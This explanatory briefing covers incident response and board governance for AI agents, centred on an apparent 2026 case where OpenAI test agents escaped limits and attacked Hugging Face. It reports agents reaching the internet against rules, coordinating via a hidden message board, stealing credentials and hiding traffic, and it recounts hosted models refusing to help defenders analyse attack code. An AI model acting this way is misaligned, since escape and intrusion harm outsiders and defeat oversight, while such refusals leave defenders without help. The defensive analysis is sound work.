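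The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because detecting misbehaviour and stopping it have different requirements. A monitor needs access to the agent's reasoning and proposed actions, which an outside firewall doesn't have. A shutdown control has to work even if the agent has taken over its own machine, so the operator should keep it on separate systems and under separate accounts. The briefing recommends both better records from agents and an independent emergency shutdown for the riskiest ones. Evron is right about where to look for misbehaviour, but his advice would be dangerous if a company took it as a reason to neglect the outside controls.

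### Agents that watch agents

A review model is also a language model, so it may share the faults of the agent it watches. If the reviewer reads the same ticket as the agent, text that takes over the agent may take over the reviewer too. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake, which research cited by Telukunta and colleagues calls monoculture risk. Using another provider's model for the reviewer should help, though the same attack could still work on both.

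Agents may also behave less responsibly when they work in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

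The agents wrote programs, either alone or in teams, and had to decide how much safety to give up. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An agent's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

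Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Once they accounted for these differences, the average gap in the sepsis task fell from 24 points to four. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

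Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even though they could send work back. It made little difference whether the manager, the other coders or dedicated reviewers did the checking, or whether they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat was also unreliable. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team and one coder also became responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any part of it.

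The study counts against the idea that having more agents check one another will make a system safe. But it covered only Claude models, and its agents were building things together rather than guarding against attacks, so it doesn't show that review models fail to catch break-ins.

The invoicing company would do better to make one monitor responsible for the whole repair than to have separate models review code, server commands and outgoing messages. Each of those models could approve its part of a repair that, as a whole, sends customer data to a stranger. The single monitor should have a written statement of what must not happen and be able to trigger a shutdown that neither it nor the maintenance agent can cancel.

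## What should a company do when its own agent attacks someone else?

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody connected them or stopped the tests permanently. A company whose agents can reach outsiders needs to decide in advance what counts as an incident, who may stop the agents and who tells the people they have harmed.

### What OpenAI knew, and who knew it

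| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Someone had administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
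| 17 July | Anyone who had read Hugging Face's announcement of the day before | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 19 July | Security responders | Something was making unusual requests with Artifactory's permissions | Began stopping ExploitGym after five and a half hours |
| 20 July | Security responders, then executives | The agents had stored Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

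On 5 July, the leaders in charge had never heard of the messages, so they could not order an investigation of them. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in that post, published the same day, it writes that they "should have". "Should have" is more accurate, because by 27 June the responders had already identified both the agents and the channel they were using.

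Outside specialists were harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, who advises security teams, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not watch Artifactory more closely once it knew that agents were exploiting it. A court would have to decide whether this was negligence in the legal sense, but the practical criticism is fair because Artifactory was the obvious place to watch after 5 July.

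Better communication might not have been enough. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees spoke anonymously, and their reported concern was about monitoring in general, not the message board specifically. But if the account is right, some of the people who could have slowed the tests had a reason not to.

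The decision on 27 June is still unexplained. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents, and their study period ended on 13 July, before the response began.

### From the alert to the shutdown

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took over the machine that ran Artifactory.

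Early on 20 July, responders shut down six sets of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running.

The responders found the link to Hugging Face because they had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and those files included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack on its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same storage account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had been in touch three days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

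OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using the research model and closely related models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later, it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version that the earlier search had missed.

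OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and rebuilt the affected cluster. It did not let even lower-risk hacking tests resume automatically. By late August, it was restarting some research under new controls, but its largest planned training run remained on hold.

### Late warnings to Australia and Philadelphia

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but it took much longer to tell the Australian government. In June an OpenAI agent got past a block on a government website with statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached files that were not public and wrote others to an internal server, although there was no evidence that it had accessed personal data. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company discovered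 this in August. OpenAI first told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox.

Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report the prime minister's complaint that officials heard about the breaches almost three months later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Most of the delay came from slow detection, which a company cannot fix afterwards. But OpenAI fully controlled how soon it sent the email after discovering the breaches and which mailbox it sent it to.

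In a smaller case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page collecting tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip ended up as spam, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

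The harm was small, but detectives could have acted on the tip, and Anthropic held the records that showed the tip was false. An operator that searches its records only for break-ins would miss a case like this, because the model only filled in a public form.

### OpenAI's revised incident plan

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Severity levels will determine which behaviour staff must escalate and how they respond. The company's examples of behaviour that could trigger escalation are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. Staff had seen the first two by 27 June.

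The new procedure covers misbehaviour that employees notice as well as automated alerts. This matters because the late-May warning came from a team. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart.

These are the right decisions to assign, but OpenAI has not published the severity levels or the roles that will make each decision. It also promises to coordinate warnings to affected parties "where appropriate", which would still have allowed the late email to Australia.

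### The Cloud Security Alliance's checklist

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, nearly 700 CISOs joined a call about the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) followed on 27 July. It includes a checklist for companies that run agents, with 15 steps by the count in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*. The Cloud Security Alliance summarises them by deadline:

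- This week, set up a response team for agent incidents under a named executive. List the agents that can run code, hold credentials, keep long-term memory or reach the internet. Block outbound access by default for the riskiest and give them an independent emergency shutdown. Reduce the number of long-lived credentials, and check that the logs capture everything agents do.
- This month, start connecting alerts across agents, accounts and systems instead of judging each alert alone. Check that an AI model will analyse malicious code during a real incident, and have a tested alternative that the company can run itself. Practise rebuilding systems from clean copies.
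- This quarter, run a tabletop exercise. Issue interim rules on agent identities, spending limits and how long to keep evidence, and include agents in the company's normal processes for managing access and changes.

The advice to connect alerts directly addresses OpenAI's failure. The advice to test a model comes from Hugging Face, whose responders found that leading models refused to examine the attack code.

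The Alliance proposes six scenarios for the exercise: an autonomous attack inside the company, a rogue agent that attacks a third party, a model that refuses to help investigators, several serious breaches at once, an agent that quickly uses up paid model time, and malicious agent activity that keeps coming back.

The checklist is expert judgement, put together in days, and nobody has measured whether companies that follow it do better. Its response playbook also draws on Hugging Face, which was the victim. An operator has to do some things that a victim does not, most importantly finding and warning the people its agent has harmed. Mogull compares such an operator to a chemical plant whose leak drifts over a town. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the risk of OpenAI's tests, and had never agreed to bear that risk.

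### A plan in six steps

Suppose the invoicing company's maintenance agent finds an old password at 2 a.m. and logs in to a supplier's system. The company could put the executive who heads its response team in charge. That executive should not depend on the agent's work.

| Step | Who decides | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | The on-call engineer, using written triggers | Only the CISO can close the incident |
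| Stop | The on-call engineer or the business owner, whoever acts first | Neither can restart the agent |
| Preserve evidence | The CISO | Staff delete nothing without the CISO's written agreement |
| Find affected parties | The CISO | The executive in charge must agree before the search ends |
| Notify | The CISO sends the first warning; the chief executive approves public statements | Lawyers can edit the warning but not hold it past a fixed time |
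| Restart | The executive in charge, on the CISO's advice | The business owner can ask for a restart but not approve one |

**Recognise.** The engineer needs triggers that require little judgement at 2 a.m. IANS recommends thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls, each paired with a response. The company could use three levels. If a limit blocks the agent, someone investigates the next day. If the agent gets past a limit inside the company, the system pages the engineer. If the agent does anything unauthorised to an outsider, including sending a false message, the engineer stops it at once. Complaints from outside and news of an attack on a company that the agents can reach should also be triggers.

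**The engineer should stop the agent** without needing to wake anyone for permission. The security consultancy FRSecure, in *The Hugging Face AI Incident Situation*, wants each agent to have a named owner with advance authority to stop it, so that a shutdown never waits for an emergency committee. In a post for the security training institute SANS, Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Alliance's briefing, lists the same authority among the briefing's recommendations. The engineer needs it too, because the owner may be asleep. An unnecessary stop would do little harm compared with a continuing attack on a supplier.

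**The company should preserve evidence.** The engineer should first stop the agent by cutting off its credentials and network access, leaving its machine intact. FRSecure advises keeping the agent's prompts, memory, logs and tool history. The company should also record each decision and the reasons for it, which would have answered the open question about 27 June. Investigators may want all of these records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

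Some evidence will be on the supplier's system. The company has to ask the supplier to collect it and to clean up, because logging in again to do either would be a second intrusion.

To find everyone affected, the CISO's team should start with every credential the agent held and every address it contacted, then check earlier tasks and other agents that had the same access. If the agent found one supplier's password in an old repository, it may have found others. The team should look for messages, form submissions and posts as well as break-ins. OpenAI found agents that had posted content, including more than 50 images of users, on outside websites without being told to.

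Finding every affected party can take months. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by late September, and ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) describes a further disclosure on 2 October. A company should therefore warn each party as it finds them instead of waiting for a complete list.

The company should give its first warning to a named person or a security team at the supplier, by phone if possible, and confirm that someone has read it. The warning should include the times of the attack, the accounts and credentials involved, the addresses the agent used and anything the agent is known to have changed, so that the supplier can search its own logs.

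Lawyers may reasonably object that an early warning could be wrong or could read as an admission of fault. The company can mostly address this by reporting only what it found in its logs and leaving out causes and blame. An early warning can also help the company work out what happened. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it was not yet sure that its agents had carried out the attack, and Hugging Face's reply helped it confirm that they had. Legal deadlines may force an earlier notice, but the supplier needs the warning even if the law doesn't require one.

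Before the agent restarts, the executive in charge should ask for an explanation of how it got out, a test showing that the route is closed, and closer monitoring of whatever it exploited. Replacing the supplier's password would not be enough if the agent could still search every repository for another one. The head of customer support should not approve the restart, because they will want the agent back quickly, as OpenAI's executives reportedly wanted their tests finished.

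### The plan against OpenAI's timeline

An agent's unauthorised internet access in late May would have counted as getting past a limit, and the team that saw it would have had to report it. A stop then would have come about six weeks before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face. It might also have changed the research model, which was still in training while the message board was in use.

The plan would have required a stop on 27 June because agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. That was 12 days before agents first ran code in the application on Modal, so stopping then could have protected Modal's customer as well as Hugging Face.

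The plan would have helped less on 5 July, when OpenAI got several steps right. It preserved Artifactory's storage and reported the flaw to the service's developer the next day, but it made a mistake when restarting the service. Even a test of the rebuilt service might have misled OpenAI, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed on 6 July, about 35 hours before agents succeeded. Only closer monitoring after the restart would have caught this, or a design without that route would have prevented it. Searching the preserved storage would presumably also have uncovered the agents' messages and shown the leaders the nature of the problem.

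On 17 July, news of the attack on Hugging Face would have prompted OpenAI to check its own agents' traffic. OpenAI might then have linked its agents to the attack up to three days sooner and stopped the tests before the agents took over its research systems.

If the alert on 19 July had been serious enough to page staff, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have led to a pause by about 13:03, even if staff had used the full hour it allows. That is about 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

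This test makes the plan look better than it is, because the plan draws on the same events. On 27 June, scanning by agents in a hacking test looked less alarming than it does now, and even with the plan, a tired engineer could have decided that no trigger applied.

### Rehearsing the decisions

The Alliance's third-party scenario is the best test of this plan, but it should begin with an ambiguous sign rather than a clear alert. At the invoicing company, that could be a supplier's email to the sales address on a Friday evening, complaining of strange logins. The company should first find out whether anyone would read it before Monday.

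The person running the exercise can then add complications from the other scenarios. For example, the agent may still be changing the company's own servers, the head of customer support may be unreachable, and the logs may include a login at a second supplier. FRSecure recommends including legal, communications, insurance and executive staff as well as engineers. During the exercise, participants should write the warning to the supplier using only the facts they have at that point, and find the phone number of someone there who can act on it.

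## How can a company respond to an attack by someone else's agent?

Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. It announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI called to say that its agents might be involved. A company that doesn't know who runs the agents can't ask the operator to switch them off. It has to stop the attack itself, then work out what the agents took and which of its systems it can still trust.

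### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's security tools produce more alerts than people can read, so a language model sorts them first. In its statement of 16 July, the company says this automated triage uncovered the break-in by linking signals from different systems that together pointed to an intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a fuller and less flattering account. According to noze, the company concedes in its timeline that several layers of defence had produced alerts, but that the system did not raise their severity as it should have. The alerts were therefore not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the triage linked the alerts late. The agents got in on a Saturday, and the statement, dated the following Thursday, puts the detection "earlier this week", so the weekend had probably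 passed. One of the repairs also suggests a late link, as a severe alert now pages someone within minutes on any day.

The delay gave the agents time to gain more access. They began running their own commands on a worker at about 16:00 UTC on the Saturday. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that made them administrators of several clusters, because someone had mistakenly put its account in the most powerful group. The next day they could reach 181 devices on the company's private network. A responder paged when the commands began would have had more than six hours to act before the agents became administrators.

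Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends alerts for a few outcomes that an attacker can hardly avoid, such as a data-processing program opening a command line or someone using a credential from an unfamiliar place. The advice fits this attack, in which the agents kept changing their methods but always needed credentials. Elastic also replayed the attack through its own alert-linking product, but it used mock data, so the demonstration can't show that the product would have caught the real attack.

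### What made the attacker unusual

Few human intruders could have kept up the agents' pace. The 7,677 actions recovered from 11 July average one every 11 seconds over the full 24 hours. Hundreds of agents tried different routes in parallel, and most attempts failed. The timeline, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, describes the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones".

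The agents also hid their traffic among ordinary web use. They sent commands to the machines they controlled, and got data back, through text-sharing sites, more than a hundred temporary web addresses and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A filter that blocks websites with a bad reputation would have let all of this traffic through.

Elastic lists signs of carelessness that Hugging Face's responders noticed in the attacking agents: they repeated steps that had already worked, followed a skilled attack with a garbled command, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches also included the names of test material, which revealed what they were looking for. These signs can help a responder recognise an agent, but a faulty script can also repeat steps, and Elastic advises against blocking activity on such evidence alone.

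The leftover material caused the most trouble. Rob T. Lee writes in the SANS post that the responders could not tell whether scattered code came from the hacking test or was a real rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The records also contained long passages of the agents' commentary. An agent may record a guess as fact, so the records can include a break-in that never happened.

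### How analysis agents rebuilt the timeline

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the base on Modal. They matched these with the company's own records and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events. The analysis agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days. That is plausible, since one person spending a minute on each event would need nearly 300 hours.

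Decoding the stolen data mattered as much as responding quickly. The attackers had compressed the data, cut it into pieces and encrypted it, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The responders found the rest by reproducing the encryption key. If they had replaced only the credentials found by the plain search, most of the stolen ones would still have worked.

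Hugging Face had the attackers' own logs and could work out their key, but most victims would have only their own records. Companies should keep those records where an intruder with administrator rights can't change them. If a victim finds the attackers' base on someone else's machine, it should ask the host for the logs rather than log in itself.

Agents that analyse an attack read text the attacker wrote, such as log entries, which could contain prompt injections. These agents should therefore have no credentials or outbound access, and someone should check their main findings against records the attacker could not have written.

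### Replacing credentials and machines

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, revoked the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police.

The order of these steps matters. The agents had taken a key for making identity tokens, so replacing stolen tokens would achieve little until the company had also replaced that key. If the attacker still has access to the company's systems when it issues new credentials, the attacker can steal those too.

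According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a system in a known good state. The alternative was to examine each machine and remove whatever the agents had left. Suppose that investigators can clean a compromised machine correctly 98% of the time. The agents ran code on 41 workers, so if the errors are independent, the chance of getting every one right is

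0.98^41 ≈ 44%.

More likely than not, at least one machine would still be compromised. The 98% figure is invented, and it is probably too high when test code looks just like a rootkit. Rebuilding avoids the problem because nobody has to decide what each suspicious file is.

Rebuilding a machine from a clean image has limits. The image may contain the flaw that let the attacker in, so the company has to fix that first. Wiping the machine destroys evidence unless someone copies the disk beforehand. The image must also be trustworthy. Hugging Face checked this for its published software by comparing digests (short codes that change if anyone alters a file) with the expected values. A company also cannot replace its customers' data with a clean image. Hugging Face had to establish separately that the agents had not changed its internal database, and it used network records to rule out bulk copying.

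The company still needs to investigate, mainly to find out what the attacker took and whom to warn. But it can trust its machines again before it finishes the investigation.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends immutable infrastructure, in which staff replace a running server with a new copy instead of altering it. A company that works this way can rebuild quickly. If the invoicing company's engineers have been adjusting its servers by hand for years, it may have no clean copy to go back to, and it would be better to discover that in a drill than during an attack.

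### When the model refuses to help

Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the logs with leading models through the providers' APIs. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. noze reports that the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and that their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one.

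The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. They ran a compressed version on their own machines to decode the agents' messages. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Providers have good reason for these safeguards, because a criminal who wants to repair or improve attack code can send the same request as a responder who wants to understand it, and the model can't identify the sender. Anthropic's test of its classifiers on its own July incidents suggested that the safeguards can also prevent real harm. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

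Even so, in July, filters designed to stop attackers constrained the defenders' requests, while OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for the attacking agents.

One proposed remedy is verified access, in which the provider checks who a customer is and relaxes the filters for defensive work. This would give responders the strongest models. But a company that applies in the middle of an attack may not get approval in time, and one that already has access becomes a better target, because an intruder who steals its API key gets a model with fewer restrictions. A provider would therefore need to tie access to particular people and machines.

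Lee prefers a model that the company has already tested, writing that "An exception process is not a fallback". *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting published four days after Hugging Face's announcement, gives the same advice. Hugging Face distributes open models and benefits when companies use them, but its own responders had needed an open model that week.

A local model needs separate machines and accounts, because it is no use on a network that the attacker controls. Large models require expensive hardware, so a small company could instead check that the firm it would call in an emergency has a local model ready. Any test of the model should use real attack code from an old incident, because a model may accept a harmless sample but refuse real attack code.

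Hugging Face complained to the providers in July, but defenders shouldn't assume that the providers have solved the problem. They should repeat the test whenever their provider releases a new model, since the filters may change too.

### Decoy credentials and systems

A decoy is a credential, account or server that looks real but that nobody has a reason to use. The invoicing company could leave a fake cloud key in a repository and set an alert for any attempt to log in with it. Lee wants companies to use many decoys, including fake package registries and whole fake clusters, because agents can't easily tell that they're fake.

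The main advantage of decoys is that they cause few false alarms. A decoy key has no legitimate use, so almost every alert should be real and the company can wake someone each time. At Hugging Face, according to Lee, the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. One attempt to use a decoy would have been a much stronger signal.

Indirect evidence suggests that agents would fall for decoys. OpenAI's agents used credentials that they found in a public dataset, and the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file. However, those credentials were real, and Lee's case for decoys is based on judgement rather than a measured rate at which agents fall for them. An agent told to look out for traps might be better at avoiding them.

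Lee also expects decoys to slow an attacker down. This seems less likely if the attacker is a large group of agents, because a few can waste time in a fake cluster while hundreds of others continue the attack.

Decoys might make an agent that has strayed from its task more likely to do harm. Some Claude models went ahead with harmful actions after concluding that they were in a simulation, and an unconvincing fake server could lead an agent to the same conclusion. This is only a guess, but a company can test it by running its own agents near a decoy in an isolated copy of its systems. On the live systems, a decoy key would also catch the company's own maintenance agent if it went looking for passwords.

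### Does good practice still work?

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). These attacks are a more common threat than hundreds of agents running an unreleased model, which few companies will face. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use tools made for security testers, who attack a company with its permission, and run them with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these security-testing tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

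The NCSC finds that these tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. But they exploit no new weaknesses, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

Much of the Hugging Face attack fits this description. Willison quotes a lesson from the timeline, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Once inside, the agents gained most from the account in the wrong group, the signing key that a compromised machine could read, and a network key that someone had left accessible. Good practice would have prevented all three weaknesses and would probably have kept the breach small. It might not have kept the agents out altogether, because they entered through flaws in Hugging Face's own data-processing code.

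The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks it has seen, and attackers may soon have better tools. OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents like OpenAI's. "Good practice" is also hard to achieve. Hugging Face is technically skilled and still had those three faults, any of which might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The agency considers the current tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. Hugging Face's experience suggests that thousands of failed attempts make an attack easier to notice but also make it harder to tell which attempt succeeded. The noise also helps only if someone is on duty to respond to it.

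David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. At Hugging Face, AI sorted the alerts and decoded the logs, but the security team cut off the attackers' network access.

The outlook has worsened quickly. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

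The invoicing company should therefore start by searching its repositories for forgotten keys, removing administrator rights that nobody needs, and making sure that a serious alert on a Saturday reaches someone with the authority to disconnect a server. It can also plant a fake cloud key the same week, which costs almost nothing. It can set up the local model a little later, as long as it has an outside firm to call in the meantime.

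## Who should be responsible for AI agents, and what should reach the board?

The public record doesn't show whether any OpenAI director heard at the time that on-call staff had decided on 27 June to let the ExploitGym test continue. Before an incident happens, a company should decide who is responsible for each agent, who sets its limits, and which events staff must report upwards.

### Owner, security team, reviewers and board

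Most published advice divides the work four ways, starting with a named owner for each agent. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without an owner, nobody is responsible for monitoring the agent, approving its actions or responding when it fails. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), suggests leaving accountability with the head of the business unit that uses the AI. At the invoicing company, that is the head of customer support, who knows what the agent is for and what an outage would cost. If that person leaves, the agent's credentials should expire unless someone else takes over as owner.

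An agent's owner should not set its limits, because the owner benefits when the agent does more. Sandlin and colleagues make a central AI leader responsible for the company-wide rules, and in many companies the CISO could fill this role. EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a ‘heartbeat’* (2026) recommends that boards give management 90 days to show five controls, with a named executive responsible. The controls are graded permission levels, access limited to what the agent needs, caps on how many changes an agent can make at once, tests with hostile outside content, and a rehearsed way to stop the agent and undo its work.

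A CISO who is responsible for AI agents has to look beyond attackers. Deneen DeFiore, the CISO of United Airlines, says so in McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, because AI also affects operations and revenue. No attacker was involved when PocketOS lost its database, so a security team that looked only for intruders would have considered the loss outside its responsibility.

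Risk staff and internal auditors then check the CISO's work. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. If the CISO's team sets the limits, runs the monitor and reports the results, the board hears only one account. Risk staff can challenge the limits before launch, and auditors can test them afterwards using records that the CISO's team can't edit. The check has to continue after launch because, as Telukunta and colleagues point out, a review board's approval of an agent doesn't show that its members can keep up with what the agent goes on to do.

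The board decides how much harm the company will accept and asks for evidence that the limits work. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, told McKinsey's panel that a board's role is to make sure the company moves fast enough, with clear guardrails where failure is unacceptable, rather than to manage AI.

To make "tolerance for harm" concrete, Telukunta and colleagues borrow the error budget from engineers who run large online services. An error budget is the agreed amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. They apply it to the quality of an agent's decisions and reduce the agent's autonomy as it uses up the budget. The invoicing company's board could allow four mistakes that customers notice each quarter. After the fourth, the agent could only propose restarts until the next quarter began.

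This works for mistakes that are frequent enough to count. The budget for break-ins at other companies has to be zero, which gives no warning before the first failure, so the board has to rely on tests of the controls.

### Which part of the board?

According to the NACD, many companies have assigned oversight of AI to their risk or audit committee, and some have set up a dedicated AI committee. The full board can also keep that oversight.

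| Home | Best reason for | Best reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Agents affect strategy, spending and risk together, and every director stays involved | It meets too rarely to follow the detail |
| Audit or risk committee | It often oversees company-wide risk and security already | Its agenda is full, and its members may know finance better than software |
| Technology or AI committee | A small, expert group has time to examine the controls closely | Other directors may stop paying attention, and it may go easy on projects it has backed |

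Gecht, who also chairs a technology committee at another company, favours the small expert group. Sandlin and colleagues are open to a technology committee but warn that a board can't rely on the knowledge of a single director or committee. They also suggest that quarterly reporting may be too slow for AI and that some boards may need reports monthly or even every two weeks.

For the invoicing company, the audit committee is probably the best choice. A small board can't easily staff another committee, and the worst things the company's agent could cause are security failures and outages, which the audit committee should already be following. The full board should still approve the tolerance for harm once a year. A company that builds or sells agents has a much stronger case for a dedicated committee.

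The board should write down whichever option it chooses. In a 2025 NACD survey with 211 respondents, more than 62% said their boards set aside time to discuss AI, but just under a quarter had put AI oversight into committee charters. Many boards therefore discuss AI without having formally decided which directors must act on a warning.

### OpenAI's two safety committees

OpenAI had formally decided who was responsible for safeguards long before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

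The committee gained formal protection in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company under the control of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but may attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

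The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the reorganisation, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

However, the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so OpenAI had no launch for the committee to stop. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the danger. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the attack, material changes to the framework go to the committee, but the passage on safety incidents mentions only notifying "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, outside authorities. OpenAI may have an unpublished rule for telling the committee, but the published one would let staff handle a serious incident without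 doing so.

After the attack, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review (Fortune, 2026). SecurityBrief reports that the company was also regularly briefing the committee on the new controls.

None of this shows whether the committee failed. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If it hadn't, OpenAI needs better reporting, but if the committee knew and let the tests continue, more reports would not help and the committee's judgement needs to change.

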